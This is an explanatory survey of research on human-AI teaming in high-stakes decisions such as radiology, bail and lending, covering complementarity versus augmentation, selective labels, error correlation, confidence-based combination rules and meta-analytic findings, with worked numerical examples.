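# Human-AI teaming and complementarity in high-stakes decisions

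## What human-AI teaming means and how it is judged

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision. For example, a radiologist and a program may both assess a chest scan to help decide whether to order a biopsy. The program uses the image to compute a 72 per cent probability that a shadow on the left lung is cancer, and displays this figure beside the scan. The radiologist has read thousands of scans and knows that the patient had pneumonia in the spring, which the program has no record of.

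The hospital could arrange this decision in three ways. The radiologist could read the scan without the program (the human alone), the program could order a biopsy whenever its figure passes some threshold (the AI alone), or both could contribute (the team). "AI" here includes both risk scores that add up a few facts about a defendant and language models tuned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the models' answers.

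A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm or can't be undone. The harm usually falls on someone other than the decision-maker: the patient, the defendant, the child whose family a social worker is assessing. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) take that person's perspective in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, asking when a patient or a regulator has good reason to accept what a human-AI team produces. The decision-maker also learns late, if ever, whether the decision was right. Unlike a chess player, who finds out within the hour that a program's advice was bad, a judge who jails someone who would have turned up for trial never learns of the mistake.

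### Complementarity and augmentation

A team achieves complementarity when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. It achieves augmentation when it does better than the human alone, whatever the AI alone would have scored. In terms of accuracy:

- complementarity: team > max(human alone, AI alone)
- augmentation: team > human alone

Many papers call complementarity "synergy". *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is one of them, and it describes an experiment that illustrates the difference between augmentation and complementarity. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone got 55 per cent right, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69 per cent. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points, which is augmentation, but the AI alone was more accurate still. The same experimenters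 then used the same set-up for classifying photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the team 90, which is complementarity. People were much better at this task than at spotting fake reviews, which may help explain why the team beat both its members.

The right standard depends on whether the AI could decide alone. Where law or professional ethics requires a doctor to decide, augmentation is a fair test. If an organisation is free to automate, augmentation is too easy a test because it doesn't compare the team with the AI alone. Researchers often measure only augmentation, which is easier. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found augmentation but not complementarity on average, and only 171 of their 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone.

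*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) uses "complementarity" for a team that performs better than the AI alone, without comparing the team to the human alone. Suppose a doctor scores 90 per cent, the AI 80 and the two together 85. The team is complementary by this definition, even though the doctor would have done better without the AI.

Even the strict definition is less demanding than it seems. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, it is relative, so a poor doctor and a poor program can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Researchers can also compute it only once they know the right answers, so it does not help the radiologist decide whether to believe the 72 per cent on the screen.

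Economists use "augmentation" in another sense. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) match American patents to occupations and count an innovation as augmenting if it improves or extends what an occupation produces, which can raise demand for its workers. One example is a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, which gives nail technicians something new to sell. An automating innovation, such as a machine for processing mail, substitutes for the work itself. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) list labour-augmenting technology as one of five kinds of technological change, and argue that only the creation of new tasks unambiguously makes human expertise more valuable. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI tool guides an untrained person through aircraft maintenance step by step. That person presumably does better with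 the tool than without it, so the tool augments the decision even though it gives the airline less reason to pay for a trained mechanic.

### Ways of sharing a decision

In by far the most common arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the AI's probability estimate on the screen. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, a person made the final decision after input from the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues define a "human-in-the-loop" as a decision-maker who can override the AI's recommendation. The timing of the advice affects what a study can measure. If the radiologist records a reading before seeing the AI's estimate, researchers can observe whether the advice changed it, though people may then cling to their first answer. If the estimate is there from the start, as in many real workplaces, researchers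 have no unaided judgement to compare with the final one.

Selective automation divides cases between a program and people. For example, a program might clear the scans it classifies with near certainty and leave the rest to radiologists. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this a logic of delegation because only one party judges each case.

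In other places the AI decides every case and a person reviews the results. The person can overrule the AI, just as they can when it only gives advice. But a recommendation has no effect until the doctor acts on it, whereas a decision under review goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, and a hurried reviewer may object to very little.

The radiologist and the program can also judge each scan without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule then combines the two answers. Campagner and colleagues examine a sceptical rule, under which a scan counts as positive only if both call it positive, and an alert rule, under which one positive is enough. Suppose each party catches 80 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. The sceptical rule then catches 64 per cent of cancers (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy patients,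 while the alert rule catches 96 per cent and wrongly flags 19 per cent. Neither rule is better in general. The sceptical rule tends to suit rare diseases, where most people tested are healthy and most possible errors are therefore false alarms, and the alert rule tends to suit common ones.

### What counts as doing better

Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equal. Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer. One reader misses 10 of the cancers and raises 40 false alarms. Another misses 30 and raises 10. The second reader is the more accurate, at 96 per cent against 95. But if a missed cancer does as much harm as 20 needless biopsies, the first reader's errors come to 240 biopsies' worth of harm and the second's to 610. (Someone who pronounced all 1,000 patients healthy would also score 95 per cent.)

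The figure of 20 is a value judgement, and the people involved may not agree on it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of lending. Lending to someone who defaults costs the lender money, while refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant and does not appear in the lender's accounts. A team of loan officers and AI could therefore look like an improvement to the bank while making borrowers worse off.

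Teams should also be judged on the time and effort they require. Ferrario and colleagues criticize the usual definition of complementarity for ignoring the size of the gain and what people had to put in to achieve it. A radiologist who gains one percentage point with the program but takes twice as long over each scan will read only half as many scans in the same time. Averages can also hide a loss, since a team may outperform both its members across all patients but do worse for one group.

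Evaluation can also account for how the decision itself affects people. For bail, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a scoring method that counts detention as a harm, along with missed court dates and new crimes. A court could predict almost perfectly who will miss a hearing and still do more harm by jailing those people than the missed hearings would have done.

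### Why the right answer is hard to learn

All of these measures require knowing which decisions were right, but the decision itself often prevents anyone from finding out. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime in the community, so nobody learns whether the judge needed to jail that person. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which the decision-makers under study determine which outcomes are recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child protection agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate. Similarly, a patient whose scan the radiologist clears gets no biopsy, and a missed tumour may come to light a year later in another hospital.

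Records of past decisions can show who was right in only some disagreements between an AI and a human. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a company on small loans. When the AI would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the records showed whether the borrower had repaid. There was no repayment record to check if the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

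Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 defendants and jails 300, and a risk score would have released 100 of those 300. Nobody can observe whether those 100 would have committed crimes if released. If all of them would have, the judge was right about all 100 and the score was wrong, and the reverse is true if none would have. The difference between the judge's error count and the score's can therefore vary by 200, which is larger than most of the differences researchers hope to detect between people and AI.

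Selective labels impair training as well as evaluation. A model trained on released defendants learns about people whom a judge already thought safe to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such a model estimates something other than what its users want to know.

Experiments can solve part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) uses a trial that randomly assigned whether the judge saw a risk score. Nobody can observe how many defendants the judge held needlessly, but that number equals all the defendants who would have behaved if released, minus those who were released and did behave. The first number is unknown, but randomization should make it the same in both groups, so it cancels when one group's count of needless detentions is subtracted from the other's. (The method assumes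 that a defendant's conduct depends on the ruling and not on whether the judge saw a score.) The trial can therefore show whether judges do better with the score than without it, which is augmentation. Complementarity is harder to demonstrate in a courtroom because it also requires knowing how well the AI does alone. No court used the score without a judge, so the method gives only a range for that.

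### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas before AI existed. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess forecast how 3,000 Illinois convicts would fare on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1954 book on "clinical versus statistical prediction", meaning expert judgement versus a mechanical rule, the psychologist Paul Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and the rule did as well or better in every one. By 1996 there were 136 studies. The rule was clearly better in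 64, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64, even though the expert had more information than the rule in most of the studies.

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for keeping the expert. A formula confidently predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula, which makes no allowance for broken legs because they are too rare to have figured in its data. This argument was an early form of the hope that people and machines would correct each other's mistakes. By 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, was looking forward to a partnership that would "think as no human brain has ever thought". Grove and Meehl rejected the vaguer claim that the two methods simply complement each other.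 If the formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject. This objection is decisive against keeping two conflicting verdicts, but weaker against a committee that starts from the formula's forecast and departs from it only when it has found something like a broken leg. A committee with that freedom may still make too many exceptions.

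## When a team can outperform both of its members

A radiologist who never overrules the program will do exactly as well as the program alone, and will do worse if she overrules it too often. Whether overruling it improves on the program's results depends on how often each of them is right when the other is wrong. Suppose the radiologist and the program have each judged the same 1,000 scans without seeing the other's answers, and the hospital has since learned the correct answer for each one.

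| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 130 | 70 |

Working alone, the AI is right on 850 of the 1,000 scans (85 per cent) and the radiologist on 800 (80 per cent). Someone who picked the right answer whenever either of them had it would be right on 930 (93 per cent). This is the oracle accuracy, the highest accuracy a team can reach if it only chooses between the two answers.

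Now let the radiologist see the AI's answers and make the final decision. On the 790 scans where the two agree there is nothing to choose between, so 720 stay right and 70 stay wrong. That leaves 210 disagreements. Let p be the share of the 130 "only AI right" scans on which the radiologist accepts the AI's answer, and q the share of the 80 "only radiologist right" scans on which the radiologist holds firm. The team is then right on 720 + 130p + 80q scans, which is more than the AI's 850 only if

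80q > 130(1 − p)

The left side is the number of AI errors the radiologist corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the radiologist rejects. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the radiologist corrects 40 errors and rejects 26 correct answers, and the team scores 86.4 per cent. This is complementarity, though well short of the oracle's 93 per cent. If p drops to 0.6, the radiologist still corrects 40 errors but rejects 52 correct answers. The team then scores 83.8 per cent, which is augmentation without complementarity.

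A radiologist who can't tell good advice from bad can't outperform the AI. One who defers to the AI in 70 per cent of disagreements, regardless of who is right, has p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, and scores 83.5 per cent. Any other fixed rate also gives a score between 80 and 85 per cent.

Outperforming the AI becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose a new program is right on 95 per cent of 1,000 scans. Both the AI and the radiologist are right on 780, only the AI on 170, only the radiologist on 20, and neither on 30. Even a radiologist who never gives up a correct answer (q = 1) can fix only 20 of the AI's errors, and so must accept its advice on more than 88 per cent of the 170 scans where only the AI is right to outperform it. The behaviour that beat the weaker AI, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, now yields 92.6 per cent, which is below the AI's 95 but well above the 86.4 per cent that the radiologist reached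 with the old program. A hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor should therefore buy the new program.

The potential gain depends on error correlation, the tendency of both members to be wrong on the same cases. If the errors in the first table were unrelated, both members would be wrong on about 30 scans (0.15 × 0.20 × 1,000), and the oracle accuracy would be 97 per cent. They are actually both wrong on 70, a correlation of about 0.28. If the radiologist got every scan wrong that the AI got wrong, the oracle accuracy would fall to 85 per cent and the radiologist could not correct any of the AI's errors.

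### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues turn this arithmetic into general theorems. They sort decisions into eight "reliance patterns", according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. In a corrective override, for instance, the person is right, the AI is wrong and the final decision is right. If the team never departs from an answer on which both members agree, two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for complementarity. Corrective overrides must outnumber rejections of correct advice, and the AI's advice must correct the person more often than it leads the person to abandon a correct answer. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition, which is the inequality above, is enough by itself.

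They then counted the patterns in seven studies in which doctors read scans, heart traces or endoscopy videos. The doctors answered first, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The counts also give p and q for each study (all figures are percentages).

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 |
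| Gut bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 |
| Small bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 |

The team achieved complementarity in the last three studies, and in all three the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the four studies where the team did not achieve it, the AI was more accurate by 3 to 11 points. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people rely on it too much, so they stop correcting it.

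Their own counts don't support that explanation. In all four failures the doctors held firm at least 85 per cent of the time when they had been right. What cost them was refusing most of the AI's correct advice when they had been wrong. In the knee study they accepted only 46 of 284 such corrections. The ulcerative colitis study also suggests that relative accuracy can matter more than behaviour. Doctors there took correct advice as rarely as those in the bowel lesion study, and gave up their own correct answers more often, yet the team beat both members because the doctors had started ahead of the AI. A strong AI does raise the bar, as the 95 per cent example shows, but these doctors were stubborn rather than deferential. Having to answer first may have encouraged this, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. (The reasons people misjudge advice come up later, with the behavioural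 experiments.)

### Whether confidence can settle disagreements

To raise both p and q, the radiologist needs some clue about who is right when the two members disagree. One obvious clue is confidence, which suggests following whichever member is surer. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this can backfire even if both members are perfectly calibrated. A member is perfectly calibrated if 90 per cent of the patients given a 90 per cent chance of disease are ill, and the same holds for every other probability.

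A small example shows how. A radiologist and a program each give 100 of 200 patients a 90 per cent chance of disease and the other 100 a 40 per cent chance. They agree on 180 patients:

- 90 patients get 90 per cent from both, and all of them are ill.
- 90 patients get 40 per cent from both, and 40 of them are ill.
- 20 patients get 90 per cent from one member (ten from each) and 40 per cent from the other, and none of them is ill.

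Both members are calibrated, and each alone is right about 150 patients. But an estimate of 90 per cent is more confident than one of 40, so a team that follows its more confident member diagnoses all 20 disputed patients as ill and is right about only 140 patients overall. Averaging the two estimates gives 65 per cent and leads to the same mistakes.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same member, it does worse than the least accurate member on some set of cases. The only exception is that a rule can safely switch to a member who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, but not to one who gives 95 per cent. Peng and colleagues compare this exception to tennis, where officials leave line calls to a machine that can make them with certainty.

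The theorem rules out only a guarantee, and only for someone who knows nothing about how the two members' errors are related. Anyone with records of the 200 patients would notice that the patients the two members disagreed on were all healthy. Calling those patients healthy gives 160 right answers, more than either member gets alone.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a method that learns from such records. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear and oven. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The statistical model assumes that each member has a hidden score for every category, that the right category tends to score higher, and that the noise in the human's and the network's scores may be correlated. It estimates that correlation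 from photographs with known labels. For a new photograph, it computes the most probable category from both members' answers and confidence.

The correlation between a person and a network was around 0.4, compared with roughly 0.7 between two people or two networks. A network could therefore be a better partner for a person than a second person was, even if the network was less accurate than the second person. Confidence helped a great deal on the most distorted photographs, where accuracy was 63.6 per cent when the method used only the two answers and 74.8 per cent when it also used both members' confidence and corrected for their habitual mistakes in particular categories.

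This result may not hold in hospitals, for two reasons. First, Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as complementary if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from beating each member alone. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Second, software combined the answers, so the experiment shows how much information the two answers contain. A person looking at the same answers may extract less.

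Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate a threshold for error correlation. They argue that above it, no rule that uses only the two members' answers and the confidence behind each can beat the better member. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and networks from the photograph data. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

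That fits the general point that shared errors leave less to correct, but the threshold is hard to use. The formula is exact only for members who barely beat guessing, and hospitals are unlikely to employ radiologists that close to chance. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with two members who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and say that their correlation must be below 0.8. Putting 80 per cent into the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot be higher than 1.

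### Knowing which cases each member handles well

A radiologist may also learn that the program struggles with certain kinds of patient. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this by dividing cases into types and giving each member an average error on each type. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. They are off by 0.75 of a grade on average, and the algorithm is off by 0.5. The averages conceal two equally common types of patient:

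| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| **Type 2** | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team gives more weight to the stronger member on each type and ends up with a lower error than either member. If the members' strengths differ less (errors of 1 and 0.5 for the doctor, 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm), the same weights give an error of 0.53, which is only augmentation. A team that heavily favours the weaker member on both types has an error of 0.79, which is higher than either member's alone.

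Complementarity is impossible in this model if the weight is the same for every type, because the team's error is then just a weighted average of 0.75 and 0.5. The radiologist who gives way in 70 per cent of disagreements regardless is in the same position. It is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. When the algorithm has the lower average error, the exact condition is

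(H − A) × average of w < covariance of w and (a − h)

Here H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, h and a are their errors on a given type, and w is the weight on the human for that type. The covariance is large when the team gives the human the most weight on the types where the algorithm does worst relative to the human. In the table, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the team's average error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's.

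Campagner and colleagues describe this model as one of fixed weights, but its weights can vary from type to type, and under the model a team with fixed weights cannot outperform both of its members. The members can also complement each other when they find the same cases hard. For example, both can do worse on blurry scans, as long as blurring hurts one much more than the other.

Donahue and colleagues also show that complementarity raises a fairness problem, because whenever the team achieves it, at least one type of patient does worse than under the doctor alone. The model assumes that the team's error on each type lies between the errors of its members. If the team improved on the doctor for every type, the algorithm would have to do at least as well as the team on every type, so the team could not beat it. In the table, the error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. This is a serious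 objection if the types line up with ethnicity, for example, but tolerable if they reflect only image quality.

### Unproven AI and shared evidence

For a new model or a new task, there may be no records to provide this knowledge about the AI. A scientist can have a language model forecast the results of 100 experiments in an afternoon, but can learn how good the forecasts are only by running the experiments. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone in this position can be sure of benefiting from the AI. Their standard is augmentation, which they call "complementarity".

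Suppose a person knows how an AI's forecasts relate to their own, but knows only that the AI's forecasts track the truth at least a little. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated (the AI tends to guess too high where the person guesses too low), the person has a strategy that is guaranteed to reduce their average squared error. They work out what the AI would be expected to forecast given their own forecast, then move their own slightly up or down depending on whether the AI's actual forecast is above or below that expected value. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if the AI is good enough, and the person poor enough, to make up for the overlap in their errors.

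GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, mostly failed to meet the easier condition. The correlation between the language model's errors and those of human forecasters was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments. The ForecastBench figure probably overstates the problem because its questions have yes-or-no answers. Any two forecasts short of certainty will both be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. The survey forecasts are of effect sizes, so their errors don't automatically fall in the same direction.

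Byun and Wilder also tried changing the prompt to make the AI's errors less correlated with human errors. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation, which was −0.338 for a contrarian-reasoning prompt on the survey experiments. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary ones, but combining them with recalibrated human forecasts cut the squared error of the human forecasts by about 6 per cent, against 3 per cent for the ordinary prompt. A gain was therefore possible even when the errors had a modest positive correlation.

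One reason a person and an AI make some of the same errors is that they rely on some of the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even though it is partly based on the same facts. For example, if 10 per cent of patients are ill and a positive blood test multiplies the odds of illness by four, a patient who tests positive has a 31 per cent chance of being ill. A doctor who counts the test twice, once directly and once through an AI warning based on it, would estimate 64 per cent.

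In their model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse because the person double counts the shared information, so the hospital should withhold it until it improves. With heavy overlap, the team is never the best choice, and the human should decide alone until the AI is good enough to do so. Where complementarity occurs, it lasts from when the AI becomes good enough to help until it becomes good enough to replace the person. It always ends if the AI keeps improving and people keep double counting, but doctors could make it last longer by learning which tests the program had already used.

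### Answers that neither member gave

Most of these results concern a choice between two finished answers, or a compromise between them. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proves that a team that only selects one of its members' answers cannot beat the oracle, however well it selects. Ferrario reserves the word "complementarity" for beating the oracle, so the radiologist who scored 86.4 per cent would not qualify. Selection is enough under the usual definition. The stricter standard is useful because it distinguishes choosing well between existing answers from finding a better one.

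When judgements are numerical, a team can easily reach a better one than either member's. If a doctor grades a disease at 2, the program grades it at 4 and the true grade is 3, their average is right although both were wrong. Donahue and colleagues exclude this possibility in their model by assuming that the team's error on each type of case lies between its members' errors. Ferrario and colleagues note that when there are several possible diagnoses, the team can also settle on one that neither member proposed at first.

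A team can also outperform both of its members on a yes-or-no decision. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which neither member alone has enough evidence to justify treatment. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have the disease, the radiologist's findings multiply the odds by 20, and the program's independent findings do the same. Alone, each would put the chance at 17 per cent and decide not to treat. Together, their findings multiply the odds by 400, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. In the table of 1,000 scans, this patient would be among the 70 on whom both were wrong, and no values of p and q could have helped.

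In the clinical studies, doctors made many final decisions that went against an answer they and the AI had both given. In the ulcerative colitis study, they corrected 52 of the 234 cases that both had got wrong, and introduced errors in only 15 of the 2,948 that both had got right. Together, these changes account for more than half of the team's gain over the doctors alone. In the X-ray study, doctors corrected 10 of 14 shared errors but changed 16 of 177 shared correct answers to wrong ones, so they would have done better to keep every answer they shared with the AI. It isn't clear that the AI led to the corrections, because the doctors were looking at the same images for a second time and some may have noticed what they had missed.

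Two parties can pool what they know more systematically by responding to each other. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) analyse a protocol in which a person and a model take turns stating a prediction, each revising it in response to the other's last one. Neither reveals the underlying evidence, which the other might be unable to use anyway, as with a patient's smell for the model or a million records for the doctor. After each case, both learn the true outcome and adjust how they predict. Collina and colleagues prove that within a limited number of rounds the predictions become about as accurate as those of the best model, from a chosen class, that has access to both sets of evidence.

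The proof assumes that wherever the combined evidence predicts better than a constant guess, at least one party's own evidence also does so, at least slightly. This assumption fails if, for example, Alice sees one coin toss, Bob sees another, and they have to predict whether the coins landed differently. Each can only say "50 per cent", and exchanging these estimates doesn't help, though they would know the answer if they told each other how their coins landed. A program that shows the radiologist only a percentage has the same limitation whenever what the radiologist has noticed matters only in combination with what the program has found.

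## What experiments find on average

For their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that had measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the team. They searched three research databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed citations to and from the papers they accepted. Papers had to be in English, describe an original experiment and report the numbers needed to compare the three arrangements. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several versions of the AI or scored performance in several ways.

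Some experiments measured accuracy, while others measured error or the quality of a text, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores (roughly, how far a typical participant is from the average), with a small correction because small samples exaggerate differences. In the fake-review experiment, the team scored 14 points higher than people alone and 4 points lower than the AI. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the team's g would be about 1.4 against people alone and −0.4 against the AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

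On average, the human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). The experiments therefore show augmentation but not complementarity. The table gives g for each comparison, and a positive value means that the team did better.

| | Effect sizes | Against the better member | Against the human alone | Against the AI alone |
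|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| **Deciding tasks** | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| **Creating tasks** | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| **AI better alone** | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| **Human better alone** | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |

On average, the teams scored 0.30 higher than AI alone, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. The headline figure is easy to misread as a finding that AI alone beat the teams, and MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), encouraged this by stating that teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own". That figure uses a tougher benchmark, measuring the teams against whichever member, human or AI, did better in each comparison.

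The clearest pattern is that teams tended to beat both members when the human was better alone, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The fake-review and bird experiments, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, fit this idea. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the oracle accuracy, or ceiling for the team, would have been about 88 per cent for reviews and 95 per cent for birds. The bird teams reached 90 per cent, most of the way from the human's 81 to the ceiling, while the review teams finished below the AI.

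The difference between deciding tasks (choosing an option or giving a number) and creating tasks (producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image) is harder to interpret. Teams showed a loss on deciding tasks and a gain on creating tasks. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain itself was not distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. But on creating tasks the teams beat the AI by much more than they beat people, so the AI of the time was probably the weaker member. The advantage of creating tasks may just be another case of teams doing well when the human is better than the AI. If so, it should shrink as models improve. It also matters less for high-stakes decisions, most of which are deciding tasks.

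The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital because results differ widely between experiments. About 98 per cent of the variation in effect sizes came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, and the groupings in the table explain only some of it. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team did better than its better member alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

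### Feedback and explanations

Most participants had little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same 74 papers. The typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 papers had experiments that told participants the right answers, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

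Teams with feedback scored 0.12 relative to their better member, and teams without it scored −0.17. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor of 2.4, which is weak evidence that feedback matters, since the data are only 2.4 times as probable if it does as if it doesn't.

Many systems explain their advice, for example by highlighting the words that made a review look fake. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made almost no difference. Berger and colleagues found that teams with explanations but no feedback scored −0.31, whereas teams with both scored 0.30 (Bayes factor 21). Without explanations, feedback had no detectable effect. Feedback may help when there are explanations because an explanation can make bad advice as convincing as good advice, until people see enough outcomes to learn which explanations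 to discount.

However, the result for teams with both feedback and explanations rests on 24 effect sizes from four papers, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the papers that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) raises a further doubt by reanalysing data from one of the four papers, in which 1,621 people judged the tone of product reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test. On average, the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but on every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. They gained by following the AI when it was right, and the feedback and explanations had not taught them to catch its errors.

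Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps only if it is accurate and prompt, which it rarely is for a judge or a radiologist. A hospital could address this by having doctors practise with the AI on old scans whose outcomes are already known. Berger and colleagues also cite a more basic criticism by Hullman, Kale and Hartline: in many experiments, even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information on the screen. Poor results in such experiments are weak evidence that people are bad at using advice.

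### Two experiments in which teams came out ahead

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had 69 people play a clothes-stocking game in a classroom. In each round the player chose how many items to order and then saw how many customers had wanted to buy. Unsold stock cost money to keep, and for one product some orders never arrived. A standard formula recommended an order size. In one version of the game, the player saw only the formula's recommendation. In another, the player also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning. In the third, the model placed the orders and the player advised it every four rounds. The score was profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

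| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, seeing the formula, with a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Person, seeing the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, seeing the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, seeing the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People who saw the language model's advice did about 10 per cent better than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. People working without the model already had the formula, so the experiment measures what a language model adds for someone who has a conventional tool.

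Unlike in the typical experiment in the meta-analysis, people in this game were almost as good as the model to begin with, saw the result of every round, and could adjust an order instead of just accepting or rejecting it. They reacted to surges in demand, cut their orders for blazers in summer, and ordered more when the model had failed to detect missing deliveries. Baek and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. They did vary who made the final decision, and the same model and players did much worse when the model placed the orders.

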